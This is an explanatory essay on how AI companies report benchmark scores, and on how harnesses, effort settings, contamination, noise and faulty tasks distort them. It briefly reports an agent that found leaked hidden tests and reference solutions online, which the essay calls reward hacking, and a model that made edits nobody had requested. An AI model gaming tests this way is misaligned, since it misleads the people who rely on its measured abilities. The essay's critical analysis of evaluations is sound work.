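# Reporting the context of capability gains in AI releases

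## From a benchmark score to a productivity gain

AI companies announce a new model in a release announcement, a web page that presents the model's uses, price and test results. Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The pass rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks that the rule counts as solved, and companies usually report a gain in capability as a higher pass rate than the previous model's. Several steps separate a higher pass rate from a gain in productivity, and the pass rate contains no information about most of them. Readers still tend to take it as a forecast of how much more work they will get done.

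OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, has the usual layout. It opens with plain-language claims, including that Astra is "the best model for software engineering to date". Tables then compare its scores with those of rival models. The test conditions are in notes at the bottom, where OpenAI explains that each score is the maximum at any effort setting (the control for how much a model reasons before it answers), and that its test set-up may give slightly different output from the ChatGPT that customers use.

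Developers also publish a system card, a longer document on a model's tests, abilities and risks that grew out of the earlier model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages. Most of them concern safety, but about forty cover capabilities, including how many attempts the model had at each task, at what effort setting, and sometimes at what cost.

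### One benchmark task

Coding is a good example because a computer can grade the work. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Suppose a user of a calendar library reports that an event set to repeat on the last day of every month disappears in April. The model receives that report and a copy of the library's code from before anyone fixed the bug. It must return a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change.

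The test software then applies the patch and runs the library's own tests, which the model has not seen. At least one of these tests failed on the old code and passed after human developers fixed it. Others, a median of 51 per task, check that the rest of the library still works. The task counts as solved only if every test passes, with no partial credit.

To find such tasks, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and altered the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue report is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human solution changes about 33 lines. The tasks are real work, but they all come from well-kept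 projects in one language and involve faults for which someone had written a test.

The harness is the software around the model that sets its instructions, tools, time and token limits (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and retries. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, points out that anyone who evaluates an AI agent evaluates the model and its harness together. In the original SWE-bench results, for example, Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program chose which files to show it, 4.8% when it was given exactly the files that the human developers had edited, and 5.9% when the researchers also cut those files down to the lines around the edits. The score tripled with no change to the model, but no engineer gets this help in practice.

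### Five links between a score and more output

For a higher pass rate to make an organisation more productive, five things have to happen in turn. Any of them can fail.

1. A harness runs the model on a task. The gain may come from the harness. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's blog post, recounts a case in which a newer model had taken to capping the number of rows its database queries returned. The habit happened to sidestep a defect in the harness, and much of the apparent improvement disappeared once an Anthropic engineer repaired it.
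2. The output passes the tests. Tests can let faulty code through or reject sound code. When Anthropic read through Fable 5.1's failures on a benchmark called DeepSWE, it found valid solutions that had failed because the hidden tests fitted only one reference answer. (A developer who rereads only its model's failures will find only the errors that hurt its score.)
3. Someone accepts the output. Working code can still be unwelcome to the people who must maintain it. FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, fails any patch that edits a file outside the task. At high effort settings Fable 5.1 met more of the correctness criteria there, yet its overall score fell, because it made more small changes that nobody had requested.
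4. The user saves time. Writing the request, waiting for the answer and checking it can eat up the hours that the model saved, which is why researchers run trials with working developers.
5. The organisation produces more. Faster work at one stage can pile up at the next. At Anthropic the number of code changes merged per day grew more than tenfold, and the system that stores and combines those changes became the company's biggest bottleneck in development.

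A score can also understate what a user gets. Anthropic's guide describes a customer-service benchmark that counted it as a failure when Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the simulated customer a better result than the task's author had foreseen.

### "Model B solves 80% of coding tasks"

A company might announce that "Model B solves 80% of coding tasks, up from 60%." It could just as accurately say that Model B solves a third more tasks than its predecessor, or that it fails half as often. All three statements describe the same two scores, and none of them measures how much work gets done.

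The largest omission is the benchmark. "Coding tasks" could refer to many different tests, and the choice of test changes both the score and the improvement over the previous model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 solved 89.1% of tasks in a version of SWE-bench with nine programming languages and 54.7% in a version with screenshots and design mock-ups. Its improvement over the previous model, Fable 5, was about one percentage point on SWE-bench Pro, which draws on larger code changes, and about 14 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical jobs that a model carries out by typing commands. A company could therefore report a small or a large gain from the same table, depending on which benchmark it chose.

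A reader of the Model B line is also missing the following:

- the harness, effort setting, number of attempts and budget behind the 80%, and whether the 60% came from the same set-up
- whether the tasks or their answers were in Model B's training data, a problem known as contamination
- whether the benchmark has faults of its own, as OpenAI and others have found in several coding benchmarks
- which tasks make up the 80%
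- whether the people responsible for the code would accept the patches
- who the users are, and what they could already do without Model B.

It matters which tasks a model solves, as well as how many. An 80% pass rate could mean that Model B solves any given task four times in five, or that it always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest. Real results can be close to the second pattern. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks, Anthropic found that a given model solved two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Someone whose work resembles the unsolved tasks gains little from trying again. Models with similar totals may also solve different tasks. In one of the 2023 tests, Claude 2 solved 110 SWE-bench tasks and SWE-Llama, a smaller specialised model, solved 91, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks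 that SWE-Llama had solved.

A lower acceptance rate can cancel the gain. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the old model produces 60 passing patches and reviewers accept two-thirds of them, while Model B produces 80 and reviewers accept half. Reviewers would then accept 40 patches from each model.

A task-level effect is the change in success, quality, time or cost on a stated kind of task. For example, Model B might pass the hidden tests 80% of the time on bug reports from popular Python libraries, compared with 60% for its predecessor. A user-level effect is the change in what a stated group of people get done when they have the AI, compared with not having it. If a developer spends ten hours of a forty-hour week on bugs and Model B halves that, the task-level effect on time is large, but the user-level effect depends on what she gets done with the five hours she saves. The two effects also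 have different baselines. The 80% and 60% figures compare Model B with an older model, so they don't estimate what either model adds for someone who had no AI before.

An unconditional claim states a gain without the conditions, tasks or users it was measured on. The Model B line and OpenAI's sentence about the best model for software engineering are both examples. In the coding table from the same OpenAI announcement, Astra leads on three of the six benchmarks. On each of the other three, at least one older Claude model scores higher, by about one point or less. "Best on three of six coding benchmarks, and close behind on the rest" would have been accurate and still impressive.

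### Why companies publish scores

People use benchmarks despite these gaps in large part because they cost less than trials with users. Anthropic's guide describes graders written in code as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, and a company can run one overnight on a model that nobody outside the company has used. A trial with users needs recruits, a comparison group and weeks of the recruits' work. Benchmarks can still be expensive to run. Jimenez and colleagues could afford to run GPT-4 on only a quarter of their tasks.

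Scores are also repeatable when the set-up stays the same, more so than most measures of office productivity would be. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 5 at 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the public leaderboard, which uses the same harness, lists it at 51.8%. For Fable 5 the figures are 42.0% and 44.5%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to noise.

Benchmarks usually put models in a sensible order too, at least when the models are far apart. Anthropic's product page for a later model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists five models' scores on two coding benchmarks from different makers. Both rank Fable 5.2 first, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fourth and Fable 5.1 last, and they differ only on second and third place. Anthropic chose which results to show, so this evidence may be selective. Two benchmarks in OpenAI's Astra table agree less closely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash comes second of six models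 on DeepSWE but last, by a wide margin, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. However, the DeepSWE scores all lie between 67% and 74%, so small differences decide the order there.

That fits a rule of thumb in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), by the AI safety researcher Chan. A large gap between two models' scores is a reasonable ground for believing the higher scorer is better, but differences in method, selective reporting and the limits of the test can easily outweigh a small gap. On this rule, a rise from 60% to 80% is worth taking seriously if both figures come from the same test under the same conditions. Chan also accepts that benchmarks have to be simple so that other people can run and reproduce them.

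Over longer periods, the scores have reflected a real change. The best model solved about 2% of SWE-bench in October 2023. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that models had gone from 40% to more than 80% in a single year on SWE-bench Verified, which *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes as a human-curated subset of 500 tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of tasks, but no plausible difference in difficulty explains such a large increase. The most recent, highest scores are less reliable than the earlier ones. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure the strongest models in February 2026 because of flawed tests and leaked answers.

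### What buyers do with them

Ganhotra worries that companies base purchases on these scores. He imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales deck and reorganises a team around it. He also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers to show that companies now routinely use outside scores when choosing a model.

Ganhotra's description matches a survey from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the CIOs it surveyed in 15 industries increasingly used external benchmarks as an initial filter, though it gives no percentage. Its only named example is LM Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between answers and is not a coding benchmark. The buyers also ran their own tests. One said, "It's hard to pick without really trialing things and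 getting employee feedback." The survey therefore supports Ganhotra's claim that scores are a regular input, but it does not show that directors like the one he imagines are common.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a follow-up survey, reported that CIOs who adopted Anthropic's models for software development cited rapid capability gains since the second half of 2024. This is some evidence from outside the benchmarks that the progress was real. The same executives reported positive returns on their AI spending, but less dramatic than posts on X would suggest. Andreessen Horowitz, which published the survey, discloses that it has invested in OpenAI and that the sample was not random and may lean towards companies further along with AI.

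Even when a careful buyer uses benchmark scores as a filter, the models that fail never get a trial. A score reported without its test conditions can therefore determine which products the company's own staff test.

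## Stating how a score was obtained

Test conditions are everything besides the model that affects a benchmark score: the harness, the tools, the effort setting, the limits on tokens and time, the number of attempts, the computing resources, the grader and the version of the benchmark. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a blog post on how to read model releases, treats a score as a function of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. Its author guesses that small changes to each of these would completely rearrange the top five on most benchmarks. Developers and outside testers have measured many of the effects, and some are larger than the usual gap between rival models.

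### Harness, effort and tools

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score depends on how few moves a model needs compared with people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives results for the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness offers every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations, a step called compaction.

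| Effort setting | Standard: score | Standard: cost of the run | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

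At low effort, changing the harness added about 80 points. Effort greatly affected scores in the Standard harness but had almost no effect in the other, so a reader can't correct for harness or effort by subtracting a fixed amount.

The reason for the gap was already known. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

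ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and the Provider Adapter as a test of how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It now publishes results from both, with labels. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8%. A footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness, but Sol's score comes from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the score rises from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain.

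On coding benchmarks the effect is usually smaller, but it can change which model leads. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, tested models from several companies in Terminus-2, a harness that provides only a command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of tasks in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 56.7% in Terminus-2, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%. Opus 4.6 therefore leads by about six points when both models use Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 leads by about four in the companies' reported scores. The largest difference CAIS saw between Codex and Terminus-2 was 25 points, for GPT-5.

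The instructions in a harness can also affect a score. Anthropic found that asking for brevity reduced the unrequested edits that had lowered Fable 5.1's score on FrontierCode, but it still reported the score from the unmodified test. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid "unrelated cleanup" and aim for "clean, mergeable code", similar to one it uses in Codex, and disclosed this in a footnote. OpenAI's table lists Astra at 64.5% and Fable 5.1 at 63.6% on the Extended version of FrontierCode. This lead of less than a point means little because only Astra had been told how to avoid a common penalty.

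Tools can matter more than a new model generation. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Anthropic measured Fable 5.1 at 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could run code and crop the image. On GDP.pdf, a set of questions about professional documents, tools made almost no difference (85.4% without, 85.1% with). Tools can also change how large an improvement appears. On BenchCAD, where the model writes code to reproduce a 3D part and is scored from 0 to 1, Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by 0.06 without tools and by 0.17 with them. Internet access is a special case because the answers may be online. When Cursor, a maker of coding software, restricted internet access and hid the projects' edit history, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

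### Budgets, attempts and failed runs

A model that runs out of time or turns fails the task even if its approach was right. OpenAI built a test from recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with a limit of 300 turns per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, but 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The launch table has the lower figure next to Astra's 39.0%, and the explanation is again in a footnote. Time limits affected earlier versions of Terminal-Bench enough that its makers lengthened the limits in version 4.0.

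The number of attempts needs stating together with the rule for combining them. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt. Pass@3 counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, and pass^3 only if all three do. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in office, shopping and data software, Anthropic reports all of these:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 81.5% | 73.1% |
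| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |

Opus 4.8 leads Fable 5.1 by more than six points on pass@3, which requires at least one success in three attempts, but trails it by about two on pass^3, which requires all three to succeed. Pass@3 suits someone who can easily check an answer and try again, while pass^3 suits someone who wants to leave the model unattended. Fable 5.1 ran with its safety filters on, which ended four of its 324 trials, while the other models ran without theirs.

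Pass@3 also depends on someone being able to recognise the correct attempt. Hidden tests do this on a benchmark, but customers don't have them. On SRE-Bench, which tests working out what a program does without its source code, Astra's success rate was 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. A user would get the full benefit of the extra attempts only with a reliable way to pick the correct one. Some harnesses run several attempts in parallel and submit the answer on which the attempts agree. The resulting score fairly measures the whole system, though each task requires several runs.

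A score also depends on how broken runs are counted. Toolathlon's public leaderboard counted runs that produced no output as failures, which affected 8 of 324 runs for Claude Sonnet 5 and 11 of 324 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own scores for the two models are three to four points higher, and it attributes the gap to these runs. Leaving tasks out can also change a score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, notes that OpenAI tested two of its 2025 models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A score of 80% on 477 tasks could correspond to anything from 76.3% to 80.9% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the other 23.

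Safety filters can also stop a run. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1 at 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, at 55.8%. Most customers can use only Fable. OpenAI's launch tables list Mythos scores in the Fable columns for two benchmarks, with a footnote explaining this.

### Computing resources, graders and versions

A coding agent installs software and runs programs during the test, so the machine it works on affects the result. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by six points between the most and least generous allocation of computing resources, a statistically significant gap (p < 0.01). According to ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic tried six configurations. Up to about three times the benchmark's specified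 resources, the increase mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, it helped the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before. Developers rarely state the hardware, but CAIS reports giving each task 8 processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 100 minutes.

Many tests of professional work have no hidden test suite, so another AI model grades the answers against a list of criteria. Anthropic, citing the paper for DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, notes that the choice of grading model can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of the systems. The rule for what counts as a pass can matter even more. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the individual criteria but completed only 19.1% of the tasks in full, and a company could report either number as the benchmark score.

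Benchmarks also change while keeping the same name. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, the product page for a model released in September 2026, lists Claude Opus 5 at 86.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Anthropic measured it at 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder test. Indexes that combine several benchmarks also change between versions. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 61.2 points on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. It scores 57 on version 5.0.1.

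### Cost per task

Most of these conditions can raise a score by using more computing, and cost per task shows how much was spent. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra costs $1.42 per task on its index at low effort and $6.24 at the highest setting. On Cursor's coding benchmark, whose results Anthropic reproduces, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at medium effort for $3.53 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% at maximum effort for $5.69. A buyer who saw only top scores would see 73.4% for Fable 5.1 and would not know that a cheaper setting already matched GPT-5.6 Sol. The top setting may not be worth its price. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work products, Fable 5.1's second-highest setting matched the highest within the margin of error and used about 25% fewer output tokens.

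Token price is a poor measure of what a task costs. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google says 3.8 Flash outperforms most larger models on DeepSWE "at a fraction of the cost". Its tokens cost about a thirteenth as much as Astra's, but Google also warns that the model takes extra reasoning steps and may use more tokens at higher effort levels, which would reduce the saving. A separate Google chart is better evidence. According to the software vendor Vellum, it plots accuracy against average cost per task and shows 3.8 Flash level with Opus 5 at far lower cost. Higher effort doesn't always cost more. In the ARC-AGI-3 table above, Astra's run in the Standard harness cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum effort.

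### The launches of early September 2026

Four companies released models within a few days in early September 2026 and reported their scores on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks. In order of release, Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, Muse Spark 1.3 75.4% and GPT-6 Astra 74.1%. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, a newsletter article from the same week, Marie (2026) argued that these scores only look like a leaderboard, because each comes from a different combination of model and harness under partly disclosed conditions. He noted that a reader might conclude from them that Meta, which makes Muse Spark, now had the best model for agentic coding.

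Marie used the companies' methodology pages to trace the scores in the comparison columns to several sources. Google took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard run by the company DataCurve, their Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from that benchmark's own leaderboard, and Opus 5's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, from Anthropic's announcement. Meta also used the DataCurve leaderboard for rivals' DeepSWE scores. For other benchmarks, it chose among its own tests, leaderboards and the developers' claims. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), includes none of this and refers readers to a separate web page for the test conditions.

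OpenAI gave no general explanation of where its rivals' scores came from. Marie noticed that its Terminal-Bench 4.0 row repeated four of Anthropic's figures exactly. OpenAI has since changed Fable 5's score in that row from Anthropic's 42.0% to the public leaderboard's 44.5%. Other rows still mix sources. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1's 52.6% matches Anthropic's own test, which ran each task ten times, while Fable 5's 21.4% matches the leaderboard, which ran each task three times. The row therefore shows a gain of 31 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but Anthropic found a gain of 28 points when it tested both models the same way.

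The size of the problem becomes clear when the same model appears in several companies' tables:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1, Claude Opus 5 | – | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| DeepSWE v1.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (partial credit), Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
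| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

The DeepSWE figures are within half a point of each other. The notes explain much of the gap between the OSWorld 2.0 figures. Anthropic used the August release of the tasks with some of its own fixes to the set-up and grading, while OpenAI used the official settings and only the tasks that work without internet access.

AutomationBench scores are the hardest to reconcile. Shepard and Salimans (2026) introduced the benchmark in *AutomationBench* for the software company Zapier. An agent has to carry out a business process across several simulated applications, such as a customer database and an inbox, and the grader checks whether the right data ended up in each. The best models scored below 10% in April. Anthropic's 26.9% comes from the official leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks. Researchers use a public set of 600 tasks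 for open comparisons, as *AssetForge* (2026) does. Meta probably used the public set, since the scores it reports for both rivals are more than 20 points higher than their leaderboard scores, but Meta doesn't identify the set on its product page.

Comparing AutomationBench scores across these tables would wrongly put Muse Spark 1.3, with 49.6% in Meta's table, ahead of Astra, with 41.4% in OpenAI's. Opus 5 appears in both tables. Muse Spark is slightly behind it in Meta's, while Astra is more than 14 points ahead of it in OpenAI's.

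Marie does not object to reusing published scores when the source is named and the method is the same. He is concerned that a company may tune the set-up for its new model and use older or less favourable results for its rivals. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* for the first Muse Spark partly addressed this by promising to report the higher of a rival's own figure and Meta's rerun. For coding and agent benchmarks, however, Meta relied on the rivals' figures wherever they existed.

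Another limitation of Meta's winning 75.4% was that companies could not yet build on the version that earned it. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reported that the score came from a maximum-effort setting that Meta was still holding back for safety testing.

### How much of a difference is chance

Even under identical conditions, a score depends partly on which tasks were chosen for the benchmark. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks, or 80%. If the benchmark's makers had picked 500 other tasks of the same kind, the score would have been slightly different. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a pass rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

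Suppose a second model scores about the same on a different set of 500 tasks, chosen independently. Both scores have an error of 1.8 points, so the error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points. Two equally good models would differ by more than twice that, about 5 points, only one time in twenty, so a 3-point lead could easily be due to chance.

But companies usually run both models on the same tasks, and comparing the results task by task is more precise. On most tasks, both models succeed or both fail, which gives no evidence about which is better. Suppose the old model solves 400 tasks and the new one solves 415, and they disagree on 35 tasks, with the new model alone solving 25 and the old model alone solving 10. If the models were equally good, each of those 35 would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in sixty. The same 3-point lead is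 then fairly good evidence that the new model is better. Readers can only do this calculation if the developer publishes results for each task, or at least the number of tasks on which the models disagree.

Models also give different answers when they repeat a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at the setting meant to make output most predictable. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. This variation can also inflate scores when OpenAI reports the best result at any effort setting. If five settings were equally good and each got a single run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the five scores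 would be about 1.7 points too high on average.

Repeating the runs reduces this kind of noise, but it doesn't add tasks. *AssetForge* notes that its three trials on AutomationBench "are not evaluations on 1,800 distinct tasks". Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which matches the formula if each of 660 to 990 trials counts as a separate task. The benchmark has only 66 tasks, so the uncertainty about how the models would do on similar work must be larger. For Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks and a similar number of trials, Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points and explains that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks.

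With 113 tasks, DeepSWE scores have a standard error of about 4 points at these pass rates. September's top three scores, 73.7%, 74.1% and 75.4%, differ by at most two tasks, which is too little to rank the models. Fable 5.1 trails Muse Spark by 8 points, but even a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five if the companies had used separate sets of tasks. They used the same set, so a task-by-task comparison might show whether the gap is real.

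Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports such results more clearly. The company, which runs the coding benchmark APEX-SWE, printed a margin next to every score: 65.5% ± 6.2 for Fable 5, 45.3% ± 6.3 for Opus 4.8, and between 40.8% and 41.5% for three other models, with similar margins. Readers can see that Fable 5 is ahead and that the order of the other four is uncertain.

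### Where developers' own scores hold up

Despite these discrepancies, the most direct check found little sign that companies inflate their results. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its results with the published ones. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The figures were 86.4% and 84.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 71.5% and 71.7% for DeepSeek R1. The largest gap among the eight was 2.8 points, and none of the gaps was statistically significant.

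Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the check could have missed a small overstatement. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, by less than 3 points each, which could easily be chance. The average difference over all eight was 0.7 points. The check would have revealed a large overstatement, at least for these models, which came out between 2023 and 2025.

The result doesn't carry over to agent benchmarks, as Epoch itself warns that other tests may behave differently. In a multiple-choice test, the model reads a question and returns a letter. The tester chooses the prompt wording, the effort setting and a few other details, but no software runs between the question and the answer, and the machine's speed doesn't affect whether the letter is right. An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task. At each step the harness determines what the model can see and remember,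 the tools determine what it can do, and the machine determines whether its programs finish. An early mistake or a lost note can spoil everything that follows, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol in the puzzle games. Two honest testers can therefore get similar scores for a model on GPQA Diamond but very different scores when they test it as an agent.

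## Stating what is wrong with the test

A tester can disclose every test condition, repeat every run and still report a misleading score, because the benchmark itself may be faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a coding task valid if every patch that satisfies the prompt passes and every other patch fails. Many tasks in the best-known coding benchmarks don't meet that standard. Some faults lower scores and others raise them, so the score alone doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

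### What can go wrong in a task

A project's own tests can depend on details of the developers' fix that nobody else would guess. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had asked for its diagrams to show the types of variables. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the prompt doesn't mention it, so a model that solves the problem using a different name fails.

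A prompt can also leave out part of the task. The developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in a single change. The benchmark's prompt describes only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

Other tests check too little. In a task from the software project Flipt, the model has to add a cache, which stores results so that the program can reuse them. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong. Dan and colleagues point out that a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass. (Even thorough tests can pass code that a project's maintainers would refuse to merge, as the evaluation group METR (2026) found.)

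Contamination raises scores in another way. When OpenAI asked Claude Opus 4.5 about a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the model named the file and function that the developers had changed and quoted a code comment word for word. A memory like this helps most on a faulty task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the prompt. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the prompt didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django, a web framework.

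An agent can also find the answer during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain of Cursor describes an agent that came across a copy of SWE-bench on the web that included the hidden tests and reference solutions. Researchers call this cheating or reward hacking because the agent gets credit without doing the work the test was meant to measure.

The grading software may have faults too. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a customer-service benchmark on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered grading, so the software graded only about half of its attempts and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing half by the benchmark's own rule, the gap closed.

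### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 of its tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks: 35.5% had tests that were too strict, 18.8% had tests that checked for things the prompt hadn't mentioned, and 5.1% had other problems.

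That comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, but it is unlikely to be near 59.4%, because OpenAI audited tasks that a good model kept failing, and a faulty test is a common reason for failure. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks by honest work, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best model at the time. A model that scored 90% would have passed at least 32 of the faulty tasks.

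To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced details of some prompts or fixes, and Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number. The finding shows that contamination was widespread among developers, but not how many points it added, because OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized. When OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probe had found fewer and milder cases.

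### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after five months, following a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, an automated filter read the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each project and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

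One of the broken tasks is about tables of contents. The prompt's examples begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model fails if it follows the prompt exactly.

A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means that the model passed 587. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 512 are sound, so even a model that passed every sound task must have passed 75 broken ones as well. Those 75 tasks account for about 10 points of its score. The result depends on which estimate of the broken tasks is right:

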